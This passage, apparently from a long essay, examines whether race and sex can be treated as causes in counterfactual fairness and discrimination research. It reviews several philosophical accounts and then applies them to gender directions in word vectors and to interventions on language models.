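Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to explain the difference between causing something and being part of it, since few people think of being Catholic as a bodily trait. Suppose a graph has arrows from *Catholic* to attending Sunday Mass, believing in the resurrection and believing that the pope is infallible. Modularity lets us change these one at a time. We could send every Catholic to a Saturday service at a temple instead of Sunday Mass, then delete the belief in the resurrection too. The graph would imply that being Catholic still meant what it means now and kept its remaining effects.

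Long before this process ended, we would no longer be calculating the effects of Catholicism. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare the process to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves a hydroxide ion, and then asking how the water behaves.

They accept that a particular Catholic can reject the pope and not have been to Mass since she was six. Their claim is that Sunday Mass helps make the category of Catholicism what it is, even for Catholics who don't attend.

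Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see sex at Berkeley in the same way. They call mathematics a "male-y thing", in that more men apply to study it and people associate it with men. The usual graph treats this pattern as an effect of sex, and researchers use it to estimate how committees would treat women who applied to the same departments as men. But if women as a group did so, mathematics would no longer be a "male-y thing", and being a female applicant would mean something else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that the committees' behaviour under those conditions would show whether they actually discriminate.

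Their main argument that such patterns are part of sex uses the example of attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, is irrational and unkind. But we would not call this discrimination in the sense that concerns the law, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. If people with attached earlobes were steered away from mathematics from childhood, rejecting them would become discrimination in that sense. They conclude that sex is a category worth protecting because of the same patterns that the graph draws as its effects.

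This does not fully support their conclusion. The way society treats women may explain why rejecting them is a serious wrong without being part of what a woman is. Similarly, drunk driving is wrong because of the accidents it causes, but those accidents are effects of drunk driving rather than part of it. We can also read the Berkeley calculation as a question about one applicant at a time, and moving one woman to the mathematics department does not change what mathematics means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would answer that we study single applicants only to learn about the general pattern. That is true, but we can learn how committees now behave by considering many such changes separately, without imagining them all happening together.

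In place of causal graphs, they propose diagrams of constitution, which would show the social facts that make up a category. Researchers would use such a diagram to ask how the meaning of the category would change if one of these facts changed. They do not draw one for sex, and it is hard to see how anyone would test one against data. Still, drawing one would require researchers to state what they mean by "sex" before calculating its effects.

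### If Nora had not been Latina

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, extend the objection to programs that make decisions about people. Suppose a bank's program refuses Nora a loan. One explanation is that she would have received it if her income had been $60,000 instead of $40,000. Another is that she would have received it if she had not been Latina. The second explanation has the same grammatical form, but it requires someone to specify what about Nora should change.

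Kasirzadeh and Smart consider three accounts of race. On the biological account, race is a bodily trait that one could imagine changing, but science has discredited it. On the sceptical account, races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. Constructivists keep the concept of race to fight injustice, and Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that the concept cannot be varied apart from that purpose. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may fit only the biological account.

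That rules out constructivism too quickly. A constructivist can ask what would have happened if Nora had held a different social position. The answer is hard to work out because much else in her life would have been different, but the question does not assume that race is biological. Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about the person the same, whereas Kusner and colleagues' definition holds fixed only what race does not influence.

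Kasirzadeh and Smart's second objection is stronger, and it resembles the problem of which white Greg to compare with Jamal. A Nora who is not Latina could have the real Nora's job and address, or the ones she would have had if she had not been Latina, and the data don't determine which version is more similar to the real Nora. Kasirzadeh and Smart offer ten sets of questions for designers to answer before using counterfactuals, including which account of race the designers have adopted and what justifies keeping almost everything else about a person fixed.

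### Jamal's degree from Howard University

Suppose an experimenter sends out thousands of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name (Greg or Jamal) and university (a mostly white one or Howard, which is historically Black). The callback rates in this example are invented.

| Name | Mostly white university | Howard University |
|---|---|---|
| Greg | 12% | 9% |
| Jamal | 8% | 7% |

Changing Greg to Jamal lowers the score by 4 points at the mostly white university and by 2 points at Howard. Changing both the name and the university lowers it by 5 points. Any of these three differences could be called the effect of race.

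If the degree is only a qualification, the experimenter should hold it fixed, and the answer is 4 or 2. If a degree from Howard is part of what makes society see an applicant as Black, holding it fixed leaves out part of race, and 5 is the better answer. The same degree also means different things for the two applicants. Employers may take Greg from Howard to be either a Black man or an unusual white student.

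The effect of one variable often depends on the value of another, and a causal model can represent this in the four percentages by adding one term to an equation. More data would not settle the dispute, because both sides can accept every number in the table and still disagree about which difference to call the effect.

### Perceived race

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, avoid the question of what race is by treating a decision-maker's perception of race as the cause. An experimenter can change an employer's perception by changing the applicant's name. Only what happens after the employer first perceives the applicant's race can be an effect of that perception.

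Weinberger objects that an audit can reveal discrimination even if nobody knows how many people read the résumé or when they noticed the name. Perception also cannot replace race everywhere in a graph. If earlier discrimination kept Jamal from obtaining a qualification, this employer's perception of his race did not cause him to lack it.

In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) ask what the employer perceives. They imagine an anthropologist who, in a society that believes in witches, shows people a woman moving a stick and muttering, sometimes with a pointed hat and warts and sometimes without. Her subjects see a witch casting a spell with a wand when the woman has the hat and warts, and a woman talking to herself with a branch when she doesn't. The anthropologist would be mistaken if she thought she had changed only the belief "this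 is a witch" and kept the action the same.

They apply this to prosecutors who decide whether to charge someone after an arrest. Let Y be the decision, D the race that the prosecutor perceives (b for Black, w for white) and x the arrest record. Researchers commonly define the effect of race as

E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)]

A graph with race and arrest record as separate causes treats the record as the same for a Black person and a white person. But if neither has earlier arrests, a prosecutor who knows that police arrest Black people more often may find that record surprising for a Black man and ordinary for a white man. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore replace x with bx for a Black person's record and wx for a white person's. They do not think "interaction" describes this well, because it suggests two separate perceptions that then combine. Similarly, we would not explain the effect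 of reading a word as an interaction between its first letter and the rest.

Psychological research gives some support to the view that sex and race cannot be separate causes. In one study, people were more likely to see a shove as violent when they thought the person shoving was Black. In another, people were more likely to classify someone as Black if the person wore low-status clothes. These findings show that the perceptions influence each other, but things that influence each other can still be separate.

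The argument matters most for interpreting the results. Gaebler and colleagues (2022) found that prosecutors charged Black and white people with similar arrest records at similar rates, and took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the conclusion assumes prosecutors ought to treat equal records equally. If prosecutors should instead take heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods into account, a lower charging rate for Black people with the same record would not be discrimination against white people.

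Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) gives the example of a 2018 National Academy of Sciences report, which noted a wealth of research on racial disparities in policing but often little data on whether race causally influences policing. How much data counts as causal evidence depends partly on what the definition of "race" includes.

The experiments are still meaningful. Sending a prosecutor the same file under two names is a well-defined change to the file, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not reject the moral conclusions that researchers have drawn from much of this work. They argue that inferring "the prosecutor discriminated" from "the name changed the decision" requires a further premise, which no experiment can supply, about which perceptions a prosecutor may act on.

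### Names as signals

Weinberger keeps race as the cause and treats the name as a signal of it. Let C be the category (race), S the signal (the name) and Y the outcome, with C → S → Y. An ordinary intervention on S would cut its link to C, so the name would no longer carry information about race. A signal manipulation instead sets S to the value it would have had if C had been different. For example, it gives a Black applicant a name he might have had if he were white. His race is unchanged, but the employer receives the signal that a white applicant would have sent.

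This also explains studies in which nobody changes a name. Grogger and Ridgeway (2006) compared traffic stops by day with stops at night, when the signal is mostly absent because police can seldom see a driver's race. If the racial gap is larger by day, the excess suggests that police were responding to race.

Weinberger answers the constructivist objection with an analogy to paintings. Buyers pay far more for an original than for a nearly identical forgery, and that preference is a social construction. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to measure the effect on its price, but one can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Being authentic is still different from being labelled authentic. Similarly, race can be a social status without being identical to the names and clothes by which people recognise it.

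Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. An anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss the hierarchy that gives capes their meaning. Weinberger agrees, but points out that putting a cape on a commoner is a good way to find out whether people treat Royals differently.

Mossé and colleagues reply that everything on the thick account's list, including universities, wealth and subordination, would have to be a signal of race rather than part of it. That leaves only appearance and ancestry as race itself, which is the thin account. Weinberger's reply thus amounts to rejecting the argument's third step. This is reasonable, since that step is the most doubtful, but it will not persuade anyone who accepts the thick account. The painting is also an easier case, because who painted it does not depend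 on any buyer. Weinberger acknowledges that what makes someone a member of a race is much less clear.

Weinberger's signal view requires the signal to be accurate, so an employer who rejects a white applicant because they mistakenly believe he is Black would not count as racially discriminating against him. Weinberger calls this consequence potentially controversial. The accuracy requirement would suit a study of typical discrimination better than a legal rule.

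### Race as a bundle

*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) divides race into elements such as names, skin colour and neighbourhood. An experimenter can change one of these elements, even though nobody can change the whole bundle.

Weinberger objects that this does not explain why experimenters choose the names they do. Bertrand and Mullainathan left out *Maurice* and *Jerome*, which are disproportionately Black names, because people in a survey did not recognise them as Black. Leaving them out makes sense if a name matters as a signal, but it is unclear why these two names should not count if a name matters as a part of race.

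Another difficulty is that different components of race can have different effects. In *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, Tolbert (2024) compares race to total cholesterol. One kind of cholesterol (LDL) raises the risk of heart disease and another (HDL) lowers it, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind increases. The effect of race may likewise depend on which component is meant.

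Tolbert also points out that if discrimination has kept every member of a group out of well-paid jobs, the data contain nobody from that group in those jobs to compare with members of other groups. For these reasons, Tolbert thinks it reasonable to withhold judgement on whether race is a cause. This caution suits surveys and court records better than audits, because in an audit the experimenter writes the résumés and can pair any name with any degree.

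### Red, crimson and a pecking bird

Mossé and colleagues accept the thick account but deny that race and its parts have to appear in the same graph. Their example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. In one model, the shade (crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise) causes the bird to peck, and in another, the colour (red or blue) does. A single graph with arrows between shade and colour would not be modular, because nobody can turn a red object blue while keeping it crimson. But we can still use the two models separately.

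A translation τ connects them. It maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The colour model is an abstraction of the shade model if, for every shade s,

P(peck | do(shade = s)) = P(peck | do(colour = τ(s)))

Changing an object to a given shade has the same effect as changing it to the colour that includes that shade. Mossé and colleagues call this causal consistency. It would fail for a bird that pecked at crimson but not at scarlet, because the effect of making an object red would then depend on the shade.

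Race plays the part of colour in their account, and names, appearance, ancestry and education play the part of shades. An audit changes a low-level feature, the name, and researchers describe the result as an effect of race. The description is correct if

P(callback | do(race₁)) − P(callback | do(race₂)) = P(callback | do(résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(résumé₂))

The second step of the original argument now requires modularity only within each model, so the conclusion no longer follows. Changing a name can also change race, just as changing a shade can also change colour.

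This solution requires the different ways of changing race to have consistent effects. Exact consistency would mean that the effects are all the same, but in the invented résumés the three differences were 4, 2 and 5 points. Mossé and colleagues also allow approximate consistency, in which almost all the separate effects are very close to their average, here about 3.7. Whether 2 is close enough to 3.7 depends on what the comparison is for, and they say that this judgement is partly moral. They consider it largely an empirical question whether race works well as a summary of many features.

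Their framework does better than a single graph in one respect. Suppose a man and a woman attend the same job interviews, both wearing skirts. In a single graph, holding clothes fixed implies that clothes are separate from gender, but the experiment is interesting because skirts are not separate from gender. With two levels, the experimenter can treat clothes as part of gender and still hold them fixed, to compare how employers treat a man who breaks the norms with how they treat a woman who follows them. The experimenter can then decide what belongs to gender separately from what a fair comparison should vary.

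The framework can also express Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's own question. Oona, for example, is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. We can ask whether she would be allowed to if she were an adult, which changes her place in the category, or if society had different norms about childhood, which changes what the category consists of. Mossé and colleagues regard both as causal questions. Discrimination could likewise mean that someone would have fared better as a member of another race, or if race itself had been different.

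This defense of causal models limits the analysis of paths. If education is part of sex, the whole pay gap in the invented workforce is the effect of sex, and there is no separate path through education to permit. A salary not yet set can still be an effect, because it is not yet part of anyone's social position. But the education women already have would no longer be a mediator. Anyone who wants to divide the gap into direct and indirect parts has to treat education as separate from sex, at least for that purpose.

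### Is *nurse* part of gender?

These arguments are about people. What follows applies them to words and language models, which neither Hu and Kohler-Hausmann nor Mossé and colleagues do in these papers.

Holland's objection that sex and race can't be manipulated doesn't apply to language models, because anyone can change a word in a prompt or a number inside a running model. It is still unclear what the changed word or number represents, and whether "gender" is the right name for it.

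The causal graphs of word vectors treat the female lean of *nurse* as an effect of gender. But a program learns the vector for *she* from the words that occur near it, and *nurse* is one of them. The difference between *he* and *she* therefore reflects what people write about women and men, including their jobs. Unlike the noise in the Kepler telescope, which existed before anyone pointed it at a star, the gender direction does not exist until the program has been trained on text about nurses and engineers. So the thick account seems more plausible for word vectors than for people.

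A defender of the graphs can point out that "my brother is a nurse" is an ordinary sentence and "my brother is a mother" is not, so *nurse* is not part of the dictionary meaning of *woman*. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that Mass is part of Catholicism even though a Catholic who skips it is still a Catholic. Similarly, nursing could be part of what gender means in a body of text without being part of any definition.

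Counterfactual data augmentation changes the whole corpus rather than one sentence, so it is more like moving every Catholic service to Saturday than like one Catholic staying at home on Sunday. It adds a copy of every text with the gender words swapped, so *nurse*, like every other word outside the list of gender words, occurs equally often with *he* and with *she*. *He* and *she* then differ only in which listed words they occur with, such as *king* or *queen*. On the thin account, this is gender with the stereotypes removed, but on the thick account, the two words now stand for a different category with much less content.

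A researcher can measure how much the gender direction differs between the original and the swapped texts, which nobody can do with a society. The researcher could train vectors on each set of texts, rotate one space to match the other, and compare the two gender directions. If they were nearly the same, occupations would contribute little to the direction, and a graph that treats gender as separate from *nurse* would be a fair approximation. If they were very different, the graph would be a wrong description of the vectors.

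Causal consistency also suggests a test for language models. Geiger and colleagues (2025), whose definitions Mossé and colleagues use, propose causal abstraction as a foundation for studying how neural networks compute their outputs. If a model has an internal variable that can accurately be called "race", different ways of changing race should have similar effects on its decisions. Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments provide some evidence of this, because the same edit shrank the racial gap whether a name or an alumni group signaled race. The models apparently combine several cues into something that behaves like one variable, at least for hiring decisions like these.

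The evidence that gender can be a separate cause is weaker. DAMA's edits to LLaMA weakened the influence of both definitions and stereotypes. The method may be too imprecise, or the model may not store what *waitress* means separately from what people expect of a nurse. If the model does not separate them, even a more precise edit could not remove the stereotype without affecting the definition.
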